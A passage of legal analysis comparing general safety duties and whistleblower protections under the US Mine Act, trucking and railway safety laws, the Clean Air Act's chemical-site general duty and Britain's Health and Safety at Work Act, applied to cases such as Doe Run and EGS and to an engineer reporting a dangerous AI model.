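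Congress deliberately left a general duty out of the Mine Act. Three members of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which decides disputes between MSHA and mine operators, made this point in *Secretary of Labor v. The Doe Run Company* (2020). Rajkovich, Young and Althen cited a 1977 Senate report for the statement that such a provision was "specifically excluded" from the Act.

Section 2 of the Act, as reprinted in MSHA's *Federal Mine Safety & Health Act of 1977* (2016), sounds like a general duty because it gives operators "the primary responsibility to prevent" unsafe conditions in their mines. But section 2 is a list of findings and purposes, and an inspector's citation must name the provision that the operator violated. On the Commission's reading, an operator owes no penalty for neglecting this responsibility unless it also violates a standard or some other part of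 the Act.

Where a standard exists, mine law is stricter than the OSH Act. MSHA must inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, and its inspectors need no warrant, whereas OSHA never inspects many of the employers it covers. An employer cited by OSHA can also defend itself by proving that an employee ignored its rule against the dangerous conduct. A mine operator can dispute how serious the violation was or how negligent the operator was, but the violation stands. National Realty, the construction company that escaped its fine after a foreman died riding on a loader, relied on its policy against riding. If the accident had happened at a quarry and a mine standard had forbidden riding, the policy could at most have reduced the penalty. Mine managers who knowingly order or authorize a violation can also be fined personally.

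### Broad standards in place of a general duty

Many mine standards are general enough to cover hazards they don't list. One of the broadest, eCFR's *Examination of working places*, applies to surface mines other than coal mines. It requires a competent person to check each working place at least once a shift, before miners start work there, for conditions that "may adversely affect safety or health". The operator must promptly tell the affected miners about any such condition and promptly start to correct it.

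This examination rule is close to a general-duty clause and in some ways broader, because the harm need not be serious and MSHA does not have to show that the industry recognizes the hazard. However, the duty to correct applies to conditions "found". If the examiner overlooks a cracked handrail, the operator may have broken the duty to examine the place properly, but the duty to repair it is harder to invoke until somebody notices the crack. A miner who reports the crack to the examiner removes that difficulty.

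The operator must also record each adverse condition the examiner finds, keep the record for at least a year, and show it to inspectors and miners' representatives. A quarry that leaves a known hazard out of its records therefore breaks the rule, whereas employers under the OSH Act have some reason to write less down, as SeaWorld's case showed.

Another broad standard, eCFR's *Safety defects; examination, correction and records*, requires operators to correct equipment defects that affect safety "in a timely manner", and to take equipment out of service if a defect makes it hazardous to keep using. The rule covers every machine and tool, but it leaves gaps that the general duty clause would fill. Henkels & McCoy violated the clause by sending employees under booms with untested bolts, even if the bolts were tight. A tight but untested bolt is not obviously a defect, so a mechanic who reported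 the same practice at a quarry might be reporting a danger but not a violation of this rule.

MSHA regulates unstable ground in similarly general terms. Its *Correction of Hazardous Conditions* requires operators of metal and nonmetal mines to take down or support any ground that creates a hazard before other work goes on beneath or beside it. For underground coal mines, Congress set a broad duty by statute. U.S. Code's *30 USC 862* requires operators to support or control the roof and walls "adequately to protect persons from falls" and to follow a detailed roof plan that the government has approved. A rule for surface coal mines, similar to the one on working places, requires operators to correct any hazardous condition that a certified examiner notes during a shift, according to J. J. Keller (2025).

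The Labor Department can issue an emergency standard for a hazard that fits none of these rules if miners face grave danger from toxic substances or "other hazards" and need the standard for protection. The standard takes effect on publication, and the department then has nine months to replace it with a permanent rule. A report of an unregulated danger can therefore lead to a new rule, but the operator's earlier conduct does not violate that rule.

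Congress did not impose a general duty on mine operators, but they make the same complaint about these broad standards that other employers make about the general duty clause, which is that it fails to give fair notice. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *MSHA's Dilemma* argues that such rules depend on subjective judgments and let inspectors find new violations in conditions that everyone had long considered acceptable. It calls the result "ambush enforcement" and gives the rule on equipment defects as an example.

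### The roof fall at the Fletcher Mine

The Commission answers that objection with a test based on what a reasonably prudent person would have understood and done. The Doe Run decision shows how much the result can depend on that test.

On January 21, 2015, John Hoodenpyle was operating a scaler in the Fletcher Mine, an underground lead, copper and zinc mine in Missouri. A scaler is a machine that knocks loose rock off the roof and walls. About 15 minutes after he started, a slab of rock weighing about 175 tons fell and crushed the machine's reinforced cab, killing him. The slab was 55 feet long, 20 feet wide and 6 feet thick.

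Nobody seems to have expected the roof to fall. The rock in that district is a hard, stable limestone, and the mine had not had a reportable unplanned roof fall since 1998. A worker with 18 years' experience installing roof bolts had bolted part of the area about two weeks earlier, and he testified that the roof had looked and sounded solid. An MSHA inspector who walked under the same rock about eight hours before it fell wrote "no loose noted" in his notes.

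MSHA nevertheless cited Doe Run under two standards. One requires ground support wherever the state of the rock, or the mine's past experience with similar rock, shows a need for it, and the support must control the ground. The other requires miners to scale loose rock from a place where falling material cannot injure them, or with other protection. MSHA's investigators never established the geological cause of the fall, but they concluded that Doe Run should have drilled test holes and used a different kind of bolt.

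The administrative law judge upheld both citations, reasoning that a fatal roof fall was itself proof of a violation. He relied on the rule for underground coal mines, which simply requires operators to support or control the roof to protect people. He admitted that the government's case would have been much more doubtful if he had considered what a prudent operator would have done.

The Commission reversed him by three votes to two. Rajkovich and colleagues reasoned that strict liability determines who pays once there is a violation, but cannot be used to prove the violation. They compared the coal rule's short command with the more qualified wording of the standards MSHA had cited, which leave the operator to judge, from the conditions and its own experience, how much support a place needs. Where a standard is this open, the government must show that a reasonably prudent person who knew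 the industry and the standard's purpose would have recognized what it required. The evidence can include accepted practice, the particular features of mining and the circumstances of the mine. Doe Run had bolted part of the area, placed Hoodenpyle under the bolted part and given him a reinforced cab, and nothing beforehand had indicated that the company needed to do more.

Commissioners Jordan and Traynor, in separate dissents, made a good argument from the text. Under the second sentence of the ground-support standard, once support is necessary, the system must "control the ground". Doe Run's lawyer had conceded that support was necessary there, so to the dissenters the only question left was whether the support had worked, and it plainly had not. Traynor added that even under the majority's test the evidence did not all favor the company. The worker who installed the bolts had not drilled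 test holes and testified that nobody had trained him to drill them.

The majority objected that the dissenters' reading would make the standard's first sentence irrelevant, because any fall in a supported area would be a violation no matter how sensible the operator's choices had been. The majority's position also fits the Commission's earlier decisions, including a 1992 case about the mining company Asarco, in which the Commission held that a ground fall does not by itself prove a violation and that the hazard must have been detectable beforehand. Judge Wright took a similar view of the OSH Act in 1973 when he refused to infer a violation from a foreman's death.

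The test matters to people who report hazards because it depends heavily on what the operator could have known. If a miner at Fletcher had heard the roof cracking that afternoon and told a supervisor, Doe Run could no longer have argued that nothing indicated a need for more support, and the report might well have been the main evidence of a violation. But a miner who had asked for different bolts on a hunch would probably not have been reporting a violation, even though the hunch would have turned out to be right.

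A mine operator that lacked fair notice of what a standard required can avoid a penalty even if the government's reading of the standard is acceptable. In a 2016 case about the mining company Hecla, the Commission accepted that a rule on examining and testing the ground could be read to require an engineering analysis. But this reading would not have been obvious to someone familiar with mining, so an operator could not have been expected to know it. A miner who asked for an engineering study there might have been right about both the danger and the meaning of the rule, even though MSHA could not penalize the mine.

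### Stopping work where there is no violation

MSHA can act against an imminent danger without finding a violation. The Mine Act defines an imminent danger as a condition or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can abate it. Under section 107(a), an inspector who finds one must order the operator to withdraw everyone from the affected area except those needed to deal with the problem and certain others. The order lasts until an inspector decides that the danger and its causes are gone, unless MSHA, the Commission or a court ends it earlier. The operator can contest the order, but neither the Commission nor a court may suspend it while the challenge is pending.

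OSHA must treat a hazard as a violation to use the general duty clause, but a withdrawal order under section 107(a) of the Mine Act requires only an imminent danger. The mine operator owes a penalty if it also violated a standard or if it disobeys the order.

A miners' representative, or a miner where there is no representative, has a right to an immediate inspection if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a violation or an imminent danger exists. The request must be written and signed, but the operator's copy omits the names of the requester and any other miners mentioned. An imminent danger in a mine is therefore more fully reportable than most lawful dangers, because an agency has both the power to act on the report and a duty to inspect.

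The power to order miners withdrawn from an imminent danger does not cover every serious hazard, because many are not imminent. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission vacated a withdrawal order in *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company* (1991) because the Act requires an impending threat that calls for immediate withdrawal, not just a hazard that may cause harm at some future time. Inspectors still have room for judgment. After a 2013 hearing about a withdrawal order at the Cloverlick No. 1 mine, a Commission judge found that the inspector had reasonably concluded that the conditions were an imminent danger. MSHA had also cited the operator under another broadly worded rule for failing to maintain safe access to working places.

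Section 107(b) applies to conditions that are not yet an imminent danger if existing technology cannot effectively abate them and nobody can give reasonable assurance that continued mining will not lead to imminent danger. The inspector notifies the operator, and the Labor Department investigates. After offering those affected a public hearing, the department may order people out of the area until the conditions are abated.

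The general duty clause does not cover hazards that nobody has a workable way to fix, whereas in a mine the lack of a technical solution is one of the conditions for stopping the work.

### Section 105(c) and the "alleged danger"

Section 105(c) of the Mine Act protects complaints "under or related to" the Act, much as section 11(c) of the OSH Act does. According to the U.S. Code's *Procedure for enforcement*, complaints protected by section 105(c) include those notifying the operator, the operator's agent or the miners' representative of "an alleged danger or safety or health violation" in a mine. Congress therefore wrote the right to complain to a supervisor into the Mine Act, whereas OSHA had to derive that right for workers under the OSH Act partly from the general duty clause.

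Judges had already reached this result under an earlier mining statute, though less directly. In *Phillips v. Interior Board of Mine Operations Appeals*, Wilkey considered the discharge of a coal miner who had told his foreman that equipment was dangerously defective. The court found that the complaint brought Phillips within the "penumbra" of the 1969 coal mine safety act. The 1977 wording protects such a complaint expressly.

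Section 105(c) does not limit "danger" to dangers that are serious, imminent or recognized, and the word "alleged" means that the danger need not turn out to be real. A miner who had reported the cracking roof at Fletcher would have been protected from retaliation even if every commissioner later agreed that Doe Run had broken no standard. The disagreement over the prudent-person test would have affected whether MSHA could cite the mine, but not the miner's protection.

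Section 105(c) also protects more people than an ordinary employment law might. The Act defines a miner as any individual who works in a mine, including contractors' employees, and section 105(c) adds job applicants and miners' representatives. The danger must be in a mine, but the definition of a mine includes retention dams and tailings ponds, where operators store the wet waste from processing ore. If an equipment operator warns that a tailings dam is weakening and could flood the town below, the danger is in a mine under that definition, although most of the people at risk are not. The mine operator could reply that the Act exists to protect miners, but the wording of section 105(c) favors the worker. An ordinary employee would have a much weaker argument under section 11(c) if the threat were only to the town.

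Miners can refuse dangerous work more easily than most other employees. The federal guide *What are my protections from retaliation and interference as a miner?* describes a right to refuse based on a good-faith, reasonable belief that a specific working condition is unsafe or unhealthy. OSHA's general rule also requires that the danger threaten death or serious injury and be too urgent to wait for an inspection.

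### Back to work before the case is over

Section 105(c)'s remedy may help miners even more than its use of the word "danger." A miner has 60 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, twice as long as under section 11(c), and the department must begin investigating within 15 days of receiving it. If the department finds that the complaint was not brought frivolously, it applies to the Commission, which must order the miner reinstated immediately, pending a final decision.

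At this stage, the miner does not have to prove retaliation or even show that it is likely. The mine operator must take the miner back and pay wages while it argues its case. Jenna Coolman, the eye clinic technician, waited three and a half years for a ruling in her favor. A miner with a similar complaint could be back at work for most of that time.

Operators can reasonably object that some temporarily reinstated miners will have lost their jobs for good reasons, and that a test excluding only frivolous complaints will let many weak ones through. Congress put the cost of delay on the operator, who decided on the dismissal and can usually afford it better. This also gives the operator a reason to want a quick decision, whereas an employer in a section 11(c) case often gains from waiting.

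The department is supposed to decide within 90 days whether the operator broke the law. If it finds no violation, the miner has 30 days to take the case to the Commission without the department. A miner who wins recovers reasonable costs and attorney's fees from the person who retaliated, who also faces a civil penalty.

### Trucks and buses: broad rules behind a violation-based law

The Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA) protects private-sector drivers, mechanics, freight handlers and others whose work directly affects the safety of commercial vehicles. It also covers independent contractors while they are driving. A commercial vehicle is generally one that is used on the highways mainly to carry cargo or passengers and that weighs at least 10,001 pounds, can carry more than ten people, or transports hazardous materials in quantities that require warning signs.

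A complaint under STAA must relate to a violation of a vehicle safety or security regulation, standard or order. The employee must reasonably believe there was a violation, according to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA) Whistleblower Protection* (2019). Reports made as part of an employee's job also count. The Department of Labor's *STAA Whistleblower Digest* quotes a ruling by the department's Administrative Review Board that extended this principle to employees whose duties include monitoring the safety of their company's trucks.

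Because the law depends on violations of other rules, the breadth of those rules matters much more than it does in a mine. Some are very precise, such as the rule that drivers of cargo trucks may drive no more than 11 hours in a 14-hour period and must take 10-hour breaks between driving periods. Others work more like a general duty. 49 CFR 392.3 forbids driving if illness or fatigue has impaired the driver's ability, or is likely to impair it, so much that driving would be unsafe. Section 392.2 makes it a federal violation to break state or local driving laws such as weight limits, so a complaint about a local traffic law can also be a complaint about a federal rule.

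A driver who has been on the road for only six hours but has hardly slept because of a sick child can continue without breaking any of the hour limits. If the driver tells the dispatcher that it isn't safe to go on, section 392.3 makes this a complaint about a violation, which is protected if the driver's belief is reasonable.

Refusing to drive is riskier. STAA protects a refusal if operating the vehicle "violates a regulation, standard, or order" on commercial vehicle safety, health or security. In *Koch Foods* (2013), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit took this to require an actual violation, so the provision does not protect a driver who is reasonably mistaken about one. In an OSHA example where the driver can be sure of a violation, an employer allows 20 hours to take a load from New York to Georgia. The trip takes at least 24 hours, with about 14 hours of driving and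 a compulsory 10-hour break. A driver who takes the break and arrives four hours late has lawfully refused to break the rule.

The tired driver cannot do this sort of arithmetic. To win a case about the refusal, the driver would have to prove that fatigue had actually made driving unsafe or was likely to do so. The breadth of section 392.3, which helped with the complaint, makes the refusal riskier, just as vague duties were a risk under New York's old actual-violation rule. The words "likely to" help a little, since the driver needs to prove only that dangerous impairment was probable. The earlier complaint may help more. OSHA tells investigators that drivers often raise a safety concern before they refuse to work, and that an employer who blames the refusal may have been reacting to the concern.

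### Refusing to drive a dangerous vehicle

STAA also gives drivers a right to refuse that does not require a violation. The driver must reasonably fear that the vehicle is dangerous enough to seriously injure "the employee or the public". A reasonable person in the driver's position must conclude that the condition creates a real danger of accident, injury or serious impairment to health. The driver must also have asked the employer to correct the condition and been unable to get it corrected.

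In OSHA's example, a driver has trouble steering a dump truck because of a defective kingpin, the main bolt that keeps the front wheel straight. The driver tells the owner, who orders the trip to go ahead anyway, and the driver refuses, fearing that someone could be badly hurt. The law protects this driver, who does not need to identify a regulation about kingpins. Even if the kingpin later turned out to be sound, the driver would still have a claim if a reasonable person would have drawn the same conclusion from the steering.

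This protection is based on danger, and it explicitly includes danger to the public, who are often the people most at risk from a runaway truck. The danger must come from the vehicle, however, so the tired driver cannot use this protection, and neither can someone who refuses to take a sound truck over an icy pass. OSHA lists driving conditions in bad weather and exposure to fumes among the common subjects of protected complaints, but a driver who refuses to drive because of ice has to show that the trip would have broken a rule.

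The meaning of "operate" affects both rights to refuse. In *TransAm Trucking* (2016), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held that the word covers driving and other uses of a vehicle within the employee's control. A driver who refuses an order to stay with a defective truck and keep its equipment running may therefore be refusing to operate it, even if the truck is parked. If "operate" meant only driving, the protection would depend on whether the employer had told the driver to drive.

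STAA's remedies fall between those for miners and those under section 11(c). An employee has 180 days to complain to OSHA and must meet the same easier causation test that applies under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, it can order reinstatement, and the order does not automatically lapse if the employer requests a hearing. Miners can be reinstated sooner, because their complaints need only be more than frivolous. Punitive damages can reach $250,000, and if the department has not reached a final decision after 210 days, an employee who did not cause the delay in bad faith can sue in federal court.

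### Railways: "hazardous safety or security condition"

The Federal Railroad Safety Act's whistleblower section explicitly protects good-faith reports of a "hazardous safety or security condition", much as section 105(c) of the Mine Act refers explicitly to danger. It also protects employees who refuse to work in the face of such a condition if it relates to their duties. Under U.S. Code's *49 USC 20109* (2020), employees responsible for inspecting or repairing equipment, track or structures may also refuse to authorize the use of any they believe to be in a hazardous condition.

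The right to withhold authorization is unusual. A track inspector who refuses to approve a section of line can stop every train on it, while a trucker who refuses a trip takes one vehicle off the road, and the company can look for another driver. This may explain why the conditions are strict. The employee must refuse in good faith and have no reasonable alternative. A reasonable person in the same position would also have to conclude that the hazard presents an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and that the matter is too urgent to resolve without refusing.

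If an inspector finds a broken rail an hour before a passenger train is due and the supervisor insists on keeping the line open, the inspector's refusal to approve the track would probably meet every requirement for protection. If the inspector instead finds timber ties that may fail next winter, a refusal would probably be unprotected, because there is time to report the ties and wait for repairs. The law would still protect the report, because a condition can be hazardous without being an imminent danger.

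The table compares what miners, truck and bus workers, and railway employees need in order to complain or refuse.

| Protected act | What it must concern | Whose safety counts | What the worker must believe or show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner's complaint | An alleged danger or a violation in a mine | Section 105(c) names nobody in particular | No proof that the danger is real |
| Miner's refusal | A specific unsafe or unhealthy working condition | Mainly miners | Good-faith, reasonable belief |
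| Trucking complaint | A vehicle safety or security rule | Anyone the rule protects | Reasonable belief in a violation |
| Refusal of an illegal trip | A federal vehicle safety, health or security rule | Anyone the rule protects | An actual violation |
| Refusal of a dangerous vehicle | The vehicle's hazardous condition | The employee or the public | Reasonable fear of serious injury, after asking for a correction |
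| Railway report | A hazardous safety or security condition | The Act names nobody in particular | Good faith |
| Railway refusal | A hazardous safety or security condition | The Act names nobody in particular | Good faith, no reasonable alternative, and a reasonable belief in urgent, imminent danger |

As in a mine, the government can act on some railway dangers without first proving a breach. Under U.S. Code's *Emergency authority*, the Secretary of Transportation can impose restrictions or prohibitions if an unsafe condition or practice causes an emergency involving a hazard of death, personal injury or significant harm to the environment. The broken rail the inspector reported could justify such an order whatever the track rules required. The failing ties probably could not, so unless they violated a track standard, the law could protect the inspector for reporting them without giving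 the government immediate power to make the railway replace them.

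## General duties that protect the public as well as workers

An engineer who warns that an AI model could help someone start an epidemic is worried about the public, but the OSH Act protects only workers. Some other general duties also protect the public. The American one most similar to the OSH Act's clause covers sites that handle extremely dangerous chemicals. In Britain, every employer has a general duty to the public, and breaching it is a crime.

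### A general duty for chemical sites

In December 1984 methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people who lived nearby. Six years later Congress added section 112(r)(1) to the Clean Air Act, the text of which is on govinfo, the federal government's online library. It applies to the owners and operators of fixed sites that produce, process, handle or store extremely hazardous substances. They have a general duty "in the same manner and to the same extent" as employers under the OSH Act's clause. They must:

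1. identify the hazards that a release could cause, using appropriate assessment techniques;
2. design and maintain a safe facility, taking the steps necessary to prevent releases;
3. minimize the consequences of any accidental release that does occur.

Congress named sixteen substances, including methyl isocyanate, and told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list at least 100. A site that holds more than a set quantity of a listed substance must also prepare a risk management plan. The general duty has no minimum quantity, as EPA's *General Duty Clause Fact Sheet* (2020) explains, and it covers unlisted chemicals that are extremely hazardous. A cold-storage company that cuts its stock of ammonia to avoid writing a plan still has the general duty.

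The OSH Act's clause does not cover a hazard that neither the employer nor its industry recognizes. The duty to identify hazards addresses this weakness by requiring a chemical company to look for them. A worker can report that the company never studied what would happen if a tank failed, even without knowing how likely the failure is. The company could reply that Congress extended the duty only as far as the OSH Act's, so it has to assess only hazards that its industry already recognizes. EPA's fact sheet gives this reply some support because it explains the duty using the OSH Act's four elements, including recognition. But a duty to identify hazards would add little if it covered only those already recognized.

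EPA concedes that nobody can check compliance with the clause against a regulation. It advises companies to follow industry codes, allow for anything unusual about their own site, and learn from accidents elsewhere in their industry. In one of its examples, a facility installed a water-based fire suppression system where it stored chemicals that react with water. The general duty required a system that suited the chemicals, whether or not a fire ever broke out. New Jersey courts want a definite standard to judge the employer by, so a worker there could cite the general duty together with the relevant industry code.

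### Only EPA can enforce it

EPA can inspect a site for deficiencies in accident prevention, according to its *General Duty Clause Enforcement Process and Authorities*. Under a provision published on govinfo, it can also respond to Clean Air Act violations by imposing penalties, ordering a company to comply, suing, or asking the Attorney General to prosecute. The maximum civil penalty in 2020 was $48,192 per day of violation, and EPA adjusts it every year for inflation.

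Lion, a training company, describes a 2016 case in which a Massachusetts food processor's refrigeration equipment released about 2,000 pounds of ammonia. Local authorities told the community to shelter in place, and one emergency responder went to the hospital. The company had to pay a $156,000 penalty and give local responders equipment worth about $119,000. The penalty covered breaches of two other environmental statutes as well as the Clean Air Act, so it does not show how much was for the general duty breach alone.

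The Act's citizen-suit provision, also on govinfo, lets any person sue a company that violates an emission standard, but Congress excluded the general duty from that right. Section 112 also creates no claim for injuries or property damage from an accidental release. People who live beside a leaking plant may still be able to sue for negligence under state law, but they cannot use the clause to make the company fix the leak.

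The bar on private suits over the general duty spares companies from defending themselves under a vague standard against neighbors with different ideas of safety. But it also means that a worker's report depends on EPA's response to be useful. If the agency has too few inspectors or doubts the report, the worker cannot ask an environmental group to use the evidence to sue over the general duty.

EPA can also act on some dangers without proving a violation, much as MSHA can order miners out of a dangerous area. If an actual or threatened release of a listed substance may create an "imminent and substantial endangerment", EPA can issue orders itself or ask a federal court to stop the danger. Unlike the general duty, this power does not cover unlisted chemicals.

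### Whether the Clean Air Act protects the person who reports

Section 322 of the Clean Air Act, which the Labor Department reprints in *Clean Air Act (CAA)*, bans retaliation against employees who start a proceeding to enforce "any requirement imposed under this Act", cause one to start, or testify in one. It also protects employees who take part in "any other action to carry out the purposes of this Act".

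Suppose a refrigeration mechanic tells EPA that a plant's ammonia pipes are badly corroded, and the plant fires him. The general duty is a requirement of the Clean Air Act, and the mechanic was trying to get EPA to enforce it. Congress's restrictions on private lawsuits should not hurt his retaliation claim. One bars citizen suits to enforce the duty, and the other concerns compensation for harm from a release. His lost wages resulted from the firing, not from a release.

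His position would be weaker if he had told only his supervisor, because section 322 does not mention complaints to an employer. The Labor Department has consistently treated internal complaints as protected, according to its *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, a collection of rulings. In 1993 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit agreed in a Clean Water Act case involving the head of a laboratory at a water treatment facility. The court wanted to encourage companies to fix problems voluntarily before anyone started a formal investigation.

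In 1984, however, the Fifth Circuit held that the whistleblower law for nuclear workers did not protect internal complaints. Congress amended that law in 1992 to protect them, but section 322 has no such language. The Fifth Circuit covers Texas and Louisiana, where much of the American chemical industry is, so a mechanic there would be wise to report a hazard to EPA as well as to the boss.

Protection also depends on the subject of the report. Section 11(c) does not cover complaints that concern only the public, and the environmental whistleblower laws do not cover complaints that concern only workers. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board explained this in *Williams v. Mason & Hanger Corp.* (2002), a case about workers who took apart nuclear weapons. It contrasted the environmental laws with the nuclear whistleblower law, which covers concerns about both employees' and the public's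 exposure to radiation.

If the mechanic reports that ammonia could collect in the machine room and poison his colleagues, section 11(c) protects him, but section 322 probably does not. If he reports that the gas could drift over the houses next door, section 322 protects him, but section 11(c) probably does not. Ammonia from a corroded pipe could easily do both, and if he reports both dangers, he would have a claim under each law.

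To be protected, a report also needs a real connection to the environment. An EPA special agent investigating suspected contracting fraud argued that the Clean Air Act protected him because the contract involved research on acid rain. In 1994 a Labor Department judge found the connection too tenuous and recommended dismissing the complaint. However, the department has accepted that concerns which merely "touch on" the environment can be protected.

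In *Williams* the Board also held that a nuclear worker does not have to cite a legal provision or prove a violation, as long as the worker reasonably believes that compliance with safety standards is in question. The Board reasoned that requiring workers to cite legal authority would make it harder to prevent nuclear accidents. The same reasoning suits a chemical plant, though the Board was interpreting the nuclear law.

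A worker has only 30 days to complain under section 322, as under section 11(c), but unlike under section 11(c), does not have to persuade the government to go to court. The Labor Department must investigate, and after a hearing it can itself order the employer to reinstate the worker and pay back wages, compensation and legal costs. A worker who loses can appeal to a federal appeals court. In California the mechanic could also use section 1102.5, whether the people in danger were colleagues or neighbors.

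None of this would help the engineer with the dangerous AI model, because a model is not a chemical that can be released into the air.

### Britain's duty to everyone an employer may affect

Section 3 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* is far wider. It requires every employer to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that its business does not expose people outside its workforce to risks to their health or safety. It applies to every industry and kind of hazard. It also covered all self-employed people until October 2015, but since then has covered them only if their businesses fit a description in regulations.

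In Britain, Catherine Coward's understaffed ward and the hungover dentist Barbara Blackburn reported could each have been a breach of this duty, because patients are among the people an employer's business may affect. Each could also have been a crime, though the American courts could not find one in either case.

The Science Museum in London was convicted although no one had fallen ill. Inspectors found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia, in two of its cooling towers. The museum argued that the prosecution had shown no actual risk to the public. On March 9, 1993, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, holding that "risk" conveys the possibility of danger. According to XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger*, the court thought that requiring actual danger would cause the "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act. A maintenance worker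 who reported the state of the towers would therefore have been reporting an existing offense.

British prosecutors have an easier task than OSHA, which must prove that a feasible precaution existed. Under section 40 of the British Act, once they prove that the business exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

In April 2006, a nine-year-old boy was visiting his grandparents at a new block of flats with heavy electric gates. He leaned through a 160-millimeter gap beside one of the gates and pressed the exit button on the inner face of the pillar, and the opening gate crushed him to death. EGS, a small company, had fitted the electrical parts. Its only director had agreed where to put the button, expecting a much narrower gap. He later saw the gap but did not recognize the hazard. A witness from the industry accepted that putting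 the button there was common practice, and no standard forbade it.

The trial judge threw out the section 3 charge because he thought the risk was not foreseeable and had too little connection with EGS. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Dyson held in *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009) that the prosecution only had to prove that the company had exposed people to a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful. It did not have to prove foreseeability or that EGS caused the accident. The button was within a child's reach, and a child had died, so EGS had a case to answer and the trial could resume.

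EGS would have had a much better defense under the American clause, because there was little sign that its industry recognized the hazard. Two years later, the Court of Appeal moved some way back toward employers. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Controlled risks*, it held in another case that foreseeability plays a part in deciding whether there is a "risk" under section 3. An employer can therefore still argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

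Employers also do not have to guard against every misfortune. In 2008 the Court of Appeal set aside a headmaster's conviction over a small boy's fatal accident on playground steps. Estates Gazette reports that the prosecution had to show a real risk, not a fanciful or hypothetical one, and that there was no evidence the school had exposed the boy to such a risk.

Section 3 can cover a company that designs something for others to use. After a terrorist attack on Glasgow Airport in 2007, British airports had to keep public vehicles 30 meters from their terminals where practically possible. C-T Aviation, a small design company, included this zone in its new layout for Luton Airport, and passengers walking from the terminal to the drop-off area then had to cross an access road. On May 16, 2009, a lorry that had been standing at the crossing drove off and killed Mary Whiting, who was 79. The driver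 said she had been in his blind spot, and a jury acquitted him of causing death by careless driving.

Another jury convicted C-T, and the judge fined it £70,000 plus £30,000 in costs. The company argued on appeal that people cross roads every day and that society tolerates the risk. In *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina (Health and Safety Executive)* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had rightly left the question to the jury. Prosecutors had noted that the crossing was two meters wide, narrower than the minimum for a regulated crossing on a public road, and had no lines to keep waiting vehicles back. C-T's design had exposed pedestrians to the risk, even though the company did not run the airport or drive the lorry.

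### Reporting a breach of section 3

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 is Britain's main whistleblower law. It protects workers who disclose information that they reasonably believe tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, such as a criminal offense, a failure to comply with any legal obligation, or danger to the health or safety of any individual. Since 2013 the worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest.

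Britain therefore protects workers who report either a violation or a danger. A report about the museum's cooling towers could have qualified under all three headings, and the worker could have relied on the danger alone without knowing about section 3.

The legal duty can still help workers who report the risk of an unlikely disaster. The Act covers a danger that has arisen, is arising or is "likely" to arise, and an employer could argue that an accident with a tiny chance of happening is not likely to endanger anyone. But Section 3 makes exposing people to the risk an offense in itself, so a worker who relies on it is reporting something that has already happened, however improbable the accident.

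The rules are simplest when the worker tells the employer. A worker who goes to an official regulator must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that regulator's responsibilities. Much stricter conditions apply to disclosures to the press. A worker who suffers retaliation can go to an employment tribunal without waiting for a government agency to take up the case. The Act also voids any agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which addresses one of the complaints in the 2024 open letter from AI employees.

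### Dangers that have never led to an accident

An employer can break the law by exposing people to a risk even if nobody is hurt, but the breach is harder to prove. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, discussed this in *Chargot* (2008), which Dyson quoted. Lord Hope said that an injury at work is itself evidence that the employer breached its duty. When nobody has been hurt, prosecutors will need to identify the particular risk and prove how the employer breached its duty. They must prove the risk beyond reasonable doubt, because the employer has to prove only that it could not reasonably have done more.

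Cases are harder to prosecute when the catastrophe has never happened. In the Science Museum case, prosecutors had evidence of bacteria in a cooling tower, and doctors already knew how those bacteria harm people. A test showing that an AI model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen is similar but weaker evidence. Experts could disagree about whether a novice could follow the instructions, and the company's lawyers would call the danger hypothetical.

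Congress avoided some of these arguments about chemicals by having EPA list hazardous ones in advance. When EPA adds a substance, it must consider how severe the effects of a release would be, how likely a release is, and how many people it could reach. Even a chemical that rarely escapes can therefore be listed if a release could kill many people. A company that stores a listed chemical would have difficulty arguing that it is harmless. If the chemical is not listed, the worker may first have to show that it is extremely hazardous.

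Congress also created the Chemical Safety Board to investigate accidental releases. The Board must investigate any release that could have killed or injured a number of people among the public, even if no one was hurt. Regulators and workers can learn from these near misses about disasters that are too rare to study directly. The Board's conclusions cannot be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which may make companies less afraid of its investigations.

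The duty to minimize the consequences of a release also lets workers report missing safeguards when the risk of a release is disputed. Engineers at a plant may disagree for years about whether a tank could fail, but everyone can see that the plant has no alarm to warn its neighbors, and a worker can report that without taking a side on the tank. A duty on AI companies to prepare for the theft of a dangerous model would work in much the same way.

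Section 3 is so broad that the regulator has to choose which breaches to pursue. Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives high priority to major hazards, such as those in the nuclear industry and construction, according to HSE's *Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974*. It tries not to duplicate the work of other regulators. Outside its priorities, it should still generally consider investigating a probable breach if the risk is high.

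If a company in London released the AI model that could help someone start an epidemic, the wording of section 3 would not rule out a prosecution. The company is an employer, and its business may affect the people an epidemic would kill. It is less clear that the company would have exposed them to the risk, since a criminal would have to misuse the model first. C-T was responsible for a risk that came about through a lorry driver's actions, but the driver was using the crossing normally and meant no harm.

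An engineer at the company would not have to answer that question before reporting the model. Under the 1998 Act, a reasonable belief that the model was likely to endanger someone's health would be enough, whatever a jury later decided about section 3.

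## What SB 1047's duty of care would have made reportable

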